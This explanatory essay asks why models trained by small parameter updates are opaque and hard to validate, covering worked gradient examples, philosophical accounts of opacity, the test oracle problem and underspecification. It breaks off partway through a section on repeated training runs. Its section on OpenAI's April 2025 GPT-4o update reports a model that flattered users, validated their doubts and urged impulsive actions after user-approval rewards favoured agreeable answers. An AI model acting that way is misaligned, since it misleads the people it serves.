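# Why machine-learning models trained by small parameter updates are hard to validate, and why their errors and biases are hard to find

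## How small updates produce a model that nobody wrote

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or the opening of a sentence, into an output, such as a label, a decision or the next word. The output depends on the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers the function uses to multiply and combine the parts of the input. A large language model has billions of them. An automatic procedure sets these numbers, not a programmer. It starts from random values, runs the model on a batch of examples, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the answers better. Each round of shifts is called an update, and training consists of thousands or millions of updates.

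Anyone who uses a machine-learning model in a bank or a hospital wants to know beforehand whether its outputs are right, and whether some people will fare worse than others for no good reason. When a person wrote the program, reading it is one way to find out, but someone who reads a trained model finds a long list of numbers. A common argument is that people can therefore judge the model only by its outputs, and that they miss errors and biases when they do. Whether the argument holds depends on how small updates produce a model.

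### A single update, by hand

Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is. The loss is that measure, a single number that is small when the output matches the target and grows as the output moves away from it. A common choice is half the square of the error. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased. Since the slopes point uphill, the procedure moves each weight the opposite way, and a number that the developers set, the learning rate, scales the size of the move. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the rule for one weight and one example, which in words is:

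new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a batch of examples, the procedure averages their gradients first.

Suppose a model has two weights and its output is w1·x1 + w2·x2. Both weights start at 0, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.5. Of the two training examples, A has the input (1, 1) and the target 1, and B has the input (1, 0) and the target 0. For this loss, the gradient is the error (output minus target) times the input. The table shows one pass through the data in each of the two possible orders.

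| Order | Example | Output | Error | Gradient | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A | 0 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| A, then B | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.5) |
| B, then A | B | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B, then A | A | 0 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The two orders give different models even though the data, starting point and rule are the same. On a new input (2, 1), the weights (0.25, 0.5) produce 1 and the weights (0.5, 0.5) produce 1.5. Example B changes nothing when it comes first, because the model already gets it right. When B follows A, it reduces w1 by 0.25, because A has increased w1. B's contribution therefore depends on the order. Stein and Raidl describe this as feedback, in which the update to any one weight depends on the current values of all the weights and changes the gradient used for the next updates.

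In this example the difference would not last, because only one pair of weights, (0, 1), fits both examples exactly, and further passes move both models towards it. After ten passes, the model trained in the order A, B has weights of about (0.02, 0.96), and the model trained in the order B, A has weights of about (0.04, 0.96). In large networks, however, very many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, so two runs need not end with the same weights.

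Experiments on real networks show that a tiny change can lead to a different model if it comes early enough in training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied an image classifier, altered the copy slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. Changing a single weight at the very start was enough to send the two networks to different solutions. To check that the solutions really differed, the researchers blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions and found that the loss rose in between, even after they reordered the neurons to line up the networks. The same small changes had much less effect once training was half a percent of the way through. Networks that had already been through a long first round of training were more stable by orders of magnitude, although for some language tasks extra training made them less stable again.

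How much data order matters also depends on what one measures. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), language models of 300 million parameters that differed only in data order ended with almost the same loss (standard deviation about 0.007). In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the kinds of text that contributed most and least to training changed at similar stages whether the researchers varied the starting weights or the data order. An image classifier in *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) was less consistent. In one run, it came to separate 2s from 7s by starting from the centre-right corner of the 7. After retraining with another data order, it started from a dot near the top and mistook more 7s for 2s. Two runs are weak evidence, but they are compatible with the steadier results, because an average over many examples can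 stay the same while the way a model reaches particular answers changes.

### The stages of training

The language model behind a chatbot is trained in several stages. Each stage uses the same kind of parameter update, but the loss comes from a different source.

In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and at each point assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that comes next in the text. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Nobody needs to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens. For leading systems, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

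*TokEval* (2026), a project that compares ways of splitting text into tokens, included a much smaller training run, for a model with 879 million weights in its main matrices. The run took 8,800 updates, each using about a million tokens. If every one of those weights moves at every update, that makes more than seven trillion separate adjustments. The list of human choices is short by comparison: a few learning rates for different groups of weights, a warm-up over the first 40 updates, and two refinements of the plain rule, Muon and AdamW, which reshape the gradient before subtracting it. Current large models use far more weights and text. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports 1.6 trillion parameters and more than 32 trillion tokens of pretraining text for its V4-Pro model.

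Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller set of examples that developers pick for a purpose, such as radiological images for a medical model. For a chat assistant, the examples are good answers to users' requests. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, describes fine-tuning on ideal responses that humans or existing models wrote.

In reinforcement learning, which needs no ideal answer, the model generates responses, a reward signal scores them, and the updates make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score may reflect human raters' preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. OpenAI combines several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their weighting shapes the model's behaviour. People steer the result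 by deciding what to reward, but nobody picks the parameter values that the updates produce.

### What a reviewer can do with an ordinary program

Suppose a library lends books for 14 days and charges 20 cents for every day after that. This rule is a specification, because it defines the correct output for every input independently of any program. If a programmer writes a line that starts the charge one day early, a reviewer can spot the mistake by reading the code. A tester who enters a return on day 14 will see a 20-cent fee where there should be none, and can trace it to the same line. The programmer can then fix the error by changing one symbol, without affecting how the program handles reservations.

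Large programs are harder to check. An operating system has millions of lines of code, no one person reads them all, and faults remain in it for years. But people wrote those lines to carry out particular steps, usually with names like "days late", and when somebody finds a fault, it can normally be traced to a place in the code and repaired.

For many tasks, nobody can write down a complete rule for the correct output, such as what counts as a picture of a cat or a good summary of a contract. This is often why developers turned to training in the first place. Some tasks do have such a rule. Anybody can check whether a list is in order, whichever kind of program sorted it. A model's weights also have no names to show what they do. Each training example affects a great many weights, and each of those weights also contributes to other outputs, so developers can't trace a wrong answer to a faulty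 line of code. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei contrasts a language model with a delivery app, which lets the customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to. He writes that when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say at a precise level why it chose one word over another.

### Validation, error and bias

Validation means gathering evidence that a model's outputs are good enough for a particular use. A model that misreads one handwritten digit in 200 may be fine for sorting post but dangerous for reading drug doses. Practitioners also use the term "validation set" for examples they keep aside while they adjust a model, but testing on those examples is only one narrow way to validate it.

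An error is an output that differs from the correct one. A specification, where one exists, defines the correct output. Without one, people have to judge, and they may disagree, for example, about whether a summary left out something important.

A bias is a systematic shift in a model's decisions caused by some attribute of the input. (Engineers also use the word for a constant they add inside a network, which is unrelated.) The only exact solution to the worked example gives x1 no weight, but after one pass in the order A, B the weight on x1 is 0.25. This is a bias, because every input with x1 = 1 gets an output 0.25 higher than the same input with x1 = 0. It is easy to see in a model with only two weights.

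A bias, in the sense of a systematic shift, may or may not be unfair. Most lenders would want a model to approve fewer applicants with low incomes, but most people would object if it approved fewer applicants with certain surnames. Deciding which biases are unfair requires a judgment about which attributes should count, and that judgment can't come from measuring the model.

Errors and biases need not occur together. A model may get 5% of cases wrong in a way unrelated to any attribute. It may also have a bias that can't be seen in any single decision. If group membership lowers one group's approval rate from 62% to 58%, each refusal may look defensible on its own, and the shift appears only when someone compares many cases.

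### The argument in four premises

With these terms, the argument that runs from small updates to unfound faults looks like this:

1. No person chose the model's parameters.
2. So nobody can read off from them why an output occurs.
3. So checking must go through the outputs.
4. Checks on outputs leave errors and biases unfound.

No person chose the parameters, but people choose much of what shapes them. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares training to growing a plant. In his account, developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the model's mechanisms emerge from these.

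Parameters that nobody chose can still be readable. Nobody chose the weights (0.25, 0.5), and they are easy to read. Something else must make large models hard to read, and their size is the obvious candidate. The training procedure is simple enough that students in a first machine-learning class often write their own version, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out. The trained network is also, in principle, an explicit formula, but according to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), in general nobody can translate that formula into the terms of the subject it is about.

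Even a complete record of training does not remove that difficulty. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) released a language model of 1.61 billion parameters with all its pretraining data and software that replays any step of the run, bit for bit, on ordinary hardware. Exact replay took some engineering because computers round after each addition and different chips add long sums in different orders, which can change the result. An auditor can now confirm that a given step followed the published recipe. Many auditors together can check the whole run and rule out secret additions to the data, but they would still have to find out what the resulting weights do.

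Developers check models mainly through their outputs. They typically alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The checks that OpenAI listed in 2025 were automated test sets, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. It is less certain that developers have to check models this way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers", but it also presents research that aims to trace those strategies inside the model.

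Checks on a model's outputs can miss faults, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Before release, the results on test sets had looked good and users in a trial had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway. The fault showed in the outputs once ordinary users had the model, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. "Our evals won't catch everything," it wrote afterwards. Donaghy and colleagues make a similar point about the preferences that training can leave in a model, some of which are difficult or even impossible to detect until somebody examines the specific domain where they appear.

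## What opacity means and which features of training cause it

The second premise is that trained models are opaque, in that nobody can tell from a model's parameters why an output occurs. Writers use "opaque" in several senses. A bank's credit model may be opaque because the bank keeps it secret, because the applicant can't read code, or because the model is too large for anyone to follow. Small parameter updates don't cause the secrecy or the applicant's inability to read code, so it matters which kind of opacity is meant.

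### Opaque to whom

Many later writers start from a definition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave with computer simulations in mind. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that is relevant to knowing whether the result is right. The process is essentially opaque if human nature makes it impossible for the person ever to know all of those elements. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time. A library's fee program is opaque to a borrower who has never seen the code, but it stops being opaque once the borrower has read and understood it.

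Humphreys's example is the agent-based simulation, in which a programmer writes rules for many individual agents and runs the program to see what pattern their interactions produce. The programmer knows every rule, but the steps between the rules and the pattern are too many and too fast for any person or group to follow.

For Humphreys, which elements of a process are relevant depends on the kind of process. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that this causes trouble however one divides the process up. If the elements of a climate simulation are large steps, such as the state of the atmosphere on each date, they seem relevant, but there are few enough that a scientist can look up the result of each one. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. The same problem arises for a neural network, since one can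 divide its computation into a few dozen layers or into billions of multiplications.

The philosophers Durán and Formanek, whom Beisbart discusses, avoid the problem by asking whether a person could check the whole computation by hand. Beisbart finds this too narrow and proposes that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits trained models better, because a person can have a complete list of steps without understanding the result, and because some models are harder to understand than others.

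These definitions don't cover the causes of opacity. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and scale (described in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, 2018). A bank that turns down a credit card application may tell the applicant only that the system has decided, even if it could find out the reasons. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) calls this shallow opacity, because the bank could end it. Lack of skill is the obstacle when a clerk receives the model's code and can't read it, although a programmer could. When scale is the obstacle, the programmer can't understand the model either. Burrell describes a mismatch between optimisation over a great many dimensions and the way people reason, and *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that people competent to understand a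 system in principle may still be unable to, because it has so many nodes and weights.

According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell separated the sources of opacity because they call for different remedies. Publishing the model ends the secrecy, and a programmer can help a clerk who can't read code, but neither step makes a billion weights easier to follow. It can be hard to tell which source is responsible. An organisation that says its model is too complex to explain may be right, or may want to avoid being held to account. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) advises against accepting such claims without scrutiny. The organisation chose the model and so chose how opaque it would be, an explainable model often performs almost as well, and useful disclosures are often possible even when nobody can explain the model fully.

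### The algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three levels at which an expert may still lack knowledge of a system, even if its developers publish everything.

Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm a system follows, the high-level rules that turn its input into its output. Systems that don't use machine learning can also lack it. Climate scientists, for example, build their models over many years by joining sub-models of the oceans, ice and clouds. They often need kludges, local fixes that make the program work but have no theoretical justification. A model with enough kludges may appear to follow a tidy algorithm while doing something else.

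Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same mathematical model in two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results. They found coding errors that other cosmologists had missed, even though everybody knew what the packages were meant to calculate.

Run transparency means knowing what happened in one run of a program, on a particular machine with particular data. In one of Creel's examples, a cosmic ray can flip a bit in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data even though the algorithm and the code are correct. The other example is the scores that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, which are based partly on the number of earlier arrests. If the police arrest members of one racial group more often for the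 same conduct, the scores will be biased against that group. A reviewer could read every line of the program and miss this bias, because it comes from how people collected the data.

Creel argues that a system can be transparent at one level and opaque at another. A neural network also involves two algorithms, one that does the learning and one that results from it. People wrote the learning algorithm and understand it. The exact replay that Donaghy and colleagues made possible adds run transparency, at least for the training of their own model. But nobody knows in general what rules the trained network follows. Creel writes that in a small enough network, an observer could trace every neuron's response to a new picture and so predict the label, but without further analysis would not know why the network got the picture right or how much each neuron contributed.

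For the same reason, a network can be opaque even when all its weights are open to view. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* accepts that the weights make a trained model transparent in a "numerically trivial sense", and uses an example from mathematics to show how limited that transparency is. In 1977 Appel and Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof required a computer to check 1,834 cases, which took over a month. Nobody can repeat all the checks by hand, so the computation is opaque by Durán and Formanek's standard. But Appel and Haken could say at any moment which case the computer had reached and what it was doing with it, because the program followed the procedure they would have used themselves.

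Now suppose someone trains a network to tell which cases four colours can handle, and it has never given a wrong answer. An observer could see all its weights and which case it was processing, but could not say how it was evaluating that case. Appel and Haken's run was long, but it followed rules short enough to understand, whereas the only exact statement anyone has of the network's rules is the full list of its weights.

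According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys later called this difficulty representational opacity, meaning that nobody can tell how the model accounts for what it models.

### Testing five suspected causes

In 2023 Anders Søgaard asked which properties of neural networks are enough to make them opaque. He first separated two questions that other writers had often treated as one. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists his distinction with several similar but not identical ones.

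A model is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, an input leads to its output. It is training-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say how, in general, its training data led to its parameters. Søgaard illustrates the distinction with two kinds of reason a doctor might give for a diagnosis of cancer. The doctor may cite a feature of the case at hand, such as a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or may cite past cases, such as earlier cancer patients who had the same symptoms.

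In both definitions, the words "in general" mean that following a single input through to its output is not enough. Creel's reason is that the one path somebody manages to follow might lead straight to an error message.

Søgaard tests whether a property causes opacity by adding it to a model that everybody regards as transparent. If the model becomes opaque, that property is enough to cause opacity by itself. He doesn't rely on removing properties from an opaque network, because the network may stay opaque even when the removed property was one of the causes, just as a book with a difficult subject and long sentences remains difficult after an editor shortens the sentences.

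He uses two kinds of transparent model. A decision tree is a set of nested questions, such as "Is it red? If so, is it a cylinder?", with an answer at the end of each branch. A Naive Bayes classifier counts how often each feature occurs with each answer in the training data, turns the counts into probabilities, and multiplies them to classify a new case. Anyone can build and use a small version of either with pencil and paper. The table gives his verdicts.

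| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has a very large number of parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Values vary smoothly and are not just yes or no | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | The output does not change in proportion to the input | No | No |
| Instrumentality | The parameters have no defined meaning | No | No |
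| Incrementality | Training uses small batches of data, one after another | No | Yes, unless the algorithm is guaranteed to reach the same model in any order |

Size is what makes outputs inexplicable. A Naive Bayes classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative may find four positive words and two negative ones in a 50-word review, and a person can understand the decision by hearing that the four outweighed the two. As reviews get longer, there are too many relevant words for anybody to keep in mind, and listing them no longer explains the decision. A decision tree with a million nested questions has the same problem. The exceptions are problems where a handful of features settles nearly every case, and a researcher can find them and write them down. Søgaard claims that many problems have no such short solution.

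Even a large Naive Bayes model is not training-opaque, because anyone can work out where each parameter came from. If the word "dull" occurs in 300 of 1,000 negative reviews, the parameter for "dull" in negative reviews is 0.3, and it would still be 0.3 if the model had a billion other parameters.

Continuity can be ruled out as a cause of opacity, because a small Naive Bayes model uses probabilities, which are continuous, and people can still understand it. Nonlinearity can be ruled out too, because people can understand small decision trees and tax systems with a higher rate above a threshold, and both are nonlinear. The most common nonlinear part of a neural network works in much the same way. Søgaard chains two threshold rules together to show how far a person can follow them. The first rule turns a number x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it alone. The second multiplies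 the result by 4 and adds 3 if the result is above 15. So 10 stays 10, while 20 becomes 83 and 40 becomes 499. No one could follow a chain of hundreds of such rules, but that would be because of the number of rules, not their nonlinearity.

Several philosophers have blamed opacity on instrumentality, arguing that the neurons inside a network have no inherent meaning. Søgaard replies that such a neuron merely combines several inputs into a new quantity, as scientists often do. Momentum, for example, is mass times velocity, and mass is itself volume times density. Adding a few such quantities to a small decision tree does not make it unreadable. One could answer that momentum has a name and a theory behind it, whereas a neuron may mix 40 inputs in proportions that match no existing concept. But size is again part of the explanation when a neuron has 40 inputs.

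The remaining feature is incrementality, which made the result in the two-weight model depend on the order of the examples. Søgaard uses decision trees to show that this dependence on order causes training-opacity. The usual method for growing a tree uses statistics of the whole data set, so the order of the examples makes no difference. ID4 and ID5 take in examples step by step and lead to training-opacity. ID5R also works step by step, but it is guaranteed to produce the same tree whatever the order, and an expert can say how the data led to that tree without knowing the order.

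The way a model was trained has no bearing on how easy it is to read afterwards. Søgaard supports this with a thought experiment. The random draw that sets a network's starting weights has a tiny but nonzero chance of producing exactly the weights that another network reached after long training. The two networks would be identical, so an expert would find them equally easy or hard to read, even though one had never processed any data.

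### Small updates without large models

A network with two weights, trained on a million examples in a random order that nobody recorded, is training-opaque because each weight is the sum of a long series of small shifts that no one can reconstruct. But the network is easy to read. If its weights were 0.25 and 0.5, as in the earlier example, a unit of the second input would add twice as much to the output as a unit of the first. A Naive Bayes model with a billion parameters is the opposite, because anyone can recalculate any parameter from the data but nobody can explain the model's decisions.

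So the second premise follows from the first only if the model is also large. Small updates and large size tend to occur together because nobody could set billions of parameters by hand, and automatic updates make models of that size possible. Small updates therefore lead indirectly to unreadable models.

Even models much smaller than current ones are too large for a person to read. Researchers can remove 95% of the parameters from some networks with only a small loss of performance, but Søgaard points out that a network of a million parameters would still have 50,000 left, far too many for a person to take in. He thinks people can summarise large networks with smaller models, but that such a summary, like a summary of a novel, becomes less faithful as it gets shorter.

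Training-opacity matters less for explaining why an output occurs, but it matters a good deal for finding which training examples caused a known fault. Two networks that start from different random weights learn most from different examples, even when they receive the same examples in the same order. This is one reason why methods that trace outputs to training data are unreliable.

Søgaard suggests that no small model is inference-opaque, though he calls this a hypothesis and admits that he has no proof that size is the only sufficient cause. A critic could object that he has tested each property alone, and that the combination of all five in a neural network may be what makes it opaque. Søgaard replies that not every network has all five, since some leave out the nonlinear parts and others restrict their parameters to two values. He also has found no small model in the literature that experts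 are unable to read, however many of the other properties it has. For example, experts can read a small online random forest, a collection of decision trees that grow as new data arrive, although it is both instrumental and incremental.

These replies show that the combination is not necessary for opacity, but they leave open whether it increases opacity. An operating system is also very large, and nobody understands all of it, but its parts have names and separate jobs, so a programmer knows roughly where to look when the printer stops working. The weights of a network have no such names. If opacity is a matter of degree, as Beisbart proposes, an operating system and a large network can both be opaque while the network is much more so. Instrumentality does not make a small model hard to read, but it seems likely to make a large one harder to read than its size alone would.

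Søgaard concludes that opacity is not peculiar to neural networks. Humphreys was writing about simulations, and Müller finds the same problem in the analysis of very large data sets. The philosopher Boge has claimed that one kind of opacity, concerning what a network has learned, is unique to deep networks. Søgaard answers that if so, it must differ subtly from inference-opacity, which people commonly attribute to other learning methods as well. For someone who has to validate a model, its size is therefore a better indication of its opacity than its type is. A bank that replaces a huge neural network with an equally huge model of another kind may be no better able to explain its decisions, while a hospital that uses a network with a dozen weights may have no difficulty explaining them.

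### Why a full record of training is not enough

A complete record of training would be hard to use, even though it would seem to remove training-opacity. Søgaard accepts that how the data led to the parameters is inaccessible only when the record is missing. But he estimates that an account of a network's history would have to summarise at least as many interactions as the number of batches times the square of the number of parameters. With a million batches and a million parameters, that is at least 10^18 interactions.

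Stein and Raidl argue that even a researcher with full access to the learning process would not fully understand it. They call this lack of understanding learning opacity, and it covers both how the weights change during training and the phenomena that appear along the way. One such phenomenon is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to do well on new ones only much later, often abruptly. A researcher could replay such a run step by step, see every weight change, and still not know why the improvement came when it did.

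Their term is therefore wider than Søgaard's. Training-opacity concerns only how the data led to the parameters, while learning opacity also covers questions such as why training is fast or slow and what kind of solution it settles on. Unlike Søgaard, Stein and Raidl look for the cause in features that training shares with complex systems in nature. The behavior of such a system can be hard to predict even when its rule is simple and completely known. They give the example of a formula from population biology that repeatedly replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x). After ten rounds, it gives about 0.53 when started from 0.51 and about 0.996 when started from 0.52.

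They identify three such features in the training of neural networks. The first is sensitivity to initialisation, the choice of starting weights. In their view, the exact starting values matter less than the strategy for choosing them, such as how widely the random values are spread. Their main evidence comes from experiments that Glorot and Bengio published in 2010. Some of the networks used the hyperbolic tangent, a function that is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1, and almost flat further out, with a slope of about 0.01 at 3. Since the size of an update depends on this slope, a neuron whose input is near 3 passes on updates about a hundred times smaller than one whose input is near zero. If the starting weights put many neurons on the flat part, learning may be very slow or fail.

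For networks of this kind, test error differed by up to 12 percentage points between initialisation strategies. Stein and Raidl compare this with ImageNet, the best-known image-recognition contest, where the winning error rate fell by 13.7 points between 2012 and 2017. The tasks differed, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how large 12 points is. They also cite a 2015 study by He and colleagues in which a network learned its task with one strategy but not with another that differed only in a single number.

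Stein and Raidl admit that it is debatable whether a change of strategy counts as a small change, since it affects every weight at once. Kwok and colleagues altered one weight and ended up with a different network, which is closer to what scientists usually mean by sensitivity to initial conditions. The two sets of results are compatible, because a single starting weight can affect which of many solutions a network reaches and the strategy can affect whether that solution is a good one.

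The second feature is the feedback between each weight and the gradient. Anybody can follow it by hand in the two-weight example, but in a network of realistic size, researchers struggle to find a usable mathematical description of where it leads. They mostly have to run the training and generalise from what they observe. Stein and Raidl draw on a critique of such experiments by Herrmann and colleagues (2024). According to the critique, experimenters concentrate on performance, leave important concepts vague, often set up tests in ways that favour the result they hope for, and use statistical tests whose assumptions rarely hold. Some published findings could not be reproduced.

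The third feature is sensitivity to the content and order of the training data. Bengio and colleagues (2009) trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with regular shapes, such as squares and circles, and then switching to more varied ones. How well the network did on new images depended on when they switched. Koh and Liang (2017) altered one training image so slightly that the change was invisible to the eye. After training with the altered image, the model's predictions changed on 16 of 30 test images. They designed the alteration to have this effect, so ordinary flaws in an image will seldom do as much. But the result shows that someone who inspects the training data carefully may still not see what will change the model's decisions.

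Stein and Raidl say that even experts lack what they call pragmatic understanding, the ability to predict roughly what a choice will lead to without doing the whole calculation, because the results of training are sensitive to the starting weights and data. There are few principled rules for choosing starting weights, and practitioners often guess and then adjust.

Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of the learning process, not from a lack of access or the limits of the human mind, and that some of it may be impossible to remove. Their evidence supports this for predicting the course of training, although some results of training are quite stable. For instance, the language models that differed only in the order of their data ended with almost the same loss. Stein and Raidl also suggest that research into reducing opacity "might be a pipe dream" unless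 developers build models to be interpretable from the outset. This claim also covers finished models, and the difficulty of predicting training does not establish it. Søgaard's thought experiment shows that how hard a finished network is to read depends only on its current weights. Even if nobody can explain how a network came to have its weights, somebody might be able to work out the rules it follows, provided that those rules have a much shorter description than the full list of weights.

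## Why good test results do not show what a model has learned

Nobody can yet work out a large model's rules from its weights, so people have to judge it mainly by its outputs, which requires a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. The tester of the library program could use the rule about 14 days and 20 cents, which gives the correct fee for any return date. No such rule exists for most trained models, so developers compare the outputs with examples that people have labelled, or ask people to rate the outputs.

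### The oracle problem

Software engineers faced this difficulty long before chatbots existed. In 1978 William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" for a procedure that decides whether a program has behaved correctly in a test. The oracle problem is that testers often have no such procedure. Barr, Harman and colleagues explain in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that researchers have found many ways to generate test inputs automatically, but these inputs are of little use if someone has to check every output by hand.

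Barr and colleagues compare real oracles with an imaginary one, the ground truth, which is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An oracle that accepts a translation only when it matches a good reference translation word for word is sound but far from complete, because it rejects every other good translation. An oracle that accepts any fluent translation may be complete but is not sound, because it also accepts fluent sentences that mean something else.

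When there is no full specification, testers can sometimes use a partial oracle, which checks only some of the program's behaviour. One kind checks how two outputs relate to each other. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of 1.3 can still check that it equals the sine of π − 1.3. Similarly, an image classifier should not change its answer from "cat" to "dog" because a photograph is slightly darker. A check like this can expose an inconsistency, but a classifier that labels both photographs of a cat "dog" will pass. If no automatic check is available, the last resort is to have a person judge the outputs, which is slow and expensive. That person may know what the program should do even though nobody has written it down.

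Open-ended questions make the problem worse, because no list of correct answers can cover every acceptable reply to someone who asks, for example, whether to leave a job. Raters can say which of two replies they prefer, but they may prefer a reply because it agrees with them. If developers also use these preferences as a reward signal, the updates will make replies that agree with the rater more likely, and the same raters will have difficulty noticing the fault.

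### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update made ChatGPT sycophantic. The company had already published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. Its staff had also discussed the risk for some time, but none of the release checks tested for it.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways to use feedback from users, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the users' ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

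Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main reward signal gives an honest reply 2 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference 1 point towards flattery. The honest reply still scores 1 point higher after any one of the changes, but with all three the flattering reply scores 1 point higher, and the updates start to make flattery more likely.

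The new model had done well before its release in an A/B test, which compared the ratings, preferences and usage of people who received it with those of other users. The company used thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, in both the test and the training, so a model that had learned to win approval would be likely to do well whether or not its answers were good.

The expert testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether their vague unease justified holding back an update with favourable measurements. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

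The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release, and that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a launch even when the measurements look good.

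A test for sycophancy would probably have caught the fault before the release. The case is evidence that good results cover only what somebody thought to measure.

### Two models with the same score

Even when a test measures the right thing and has correct labels, a perfect score may not show what the model has learned. For example, a lender might want to use the earlier model with two weights, whose output is w1·x1 + w2·x2, to decide on loans. The input x1 is 1 if the applicant has a steady income, x2 is 1 if the applicant has a savings account with the lender, and each is 0 otherwise. In the lender's records, every past borrower had both or neither. Those with both repaid, so their target is 1, and those with neither did not, so their target is 0.

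For a borrower with both, the output is w1 + w2, so any two weights that sum to 1 fit the records perfectly. The starting weights determine which pair training reaches. The input (0, 0) has a gradient of zero, so it changes neither weight. The input (1, 1) gives both weights the same gradient, so every update moves them by the same amount and the difference between them never changes.

With a learning rate of 0.5, one update brings the error on (1, 1) to zero. If the weights start at (0, 0), the output is 0 and the error is −1, so both weights rise by 0.5. If they start at (0.4, 0), the output is 0.4 and the error is −0.6, so both rise by 0.3. The lender approves a loan if the output is at least 0.6.

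| Starting weights | Weights after training | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (0, 0) | Output on (1, 0) | Decision on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Refuse |
| (0.4, 0) | (0.7, 0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | Approve |

The lender may have held some records out of training to use as a test. But every borrower in those records also has both features or neither, so both models get every case right. The models give different answers for the first applicant who has a steady income but no savings account, and the lender can't tell from its data which one is correct.

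*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. This becomes a problem when the models behave differently on other inputs.

Underspecification can occur even in a small, transparent model. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2. The two versions fit the early weeks equally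 well, but at the peak of the epidemic the first has about 30% of the population infected at once and the second about 4.5%.

Anyone who reads the parameters of these small models can see that they will make different predictions. Nobody can compare networks of a billion weights this way, so their differences stay hidden until somebody tries an input on which they disagree.

### Fifty networks from one recipe

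D'Amour and colleagues tested whether realistic systems are underspecified by training models repeatedly on the same data. They usually changed only the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. They confirmed that the resulting models did about equally well on a held-out test, then compared them on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour.

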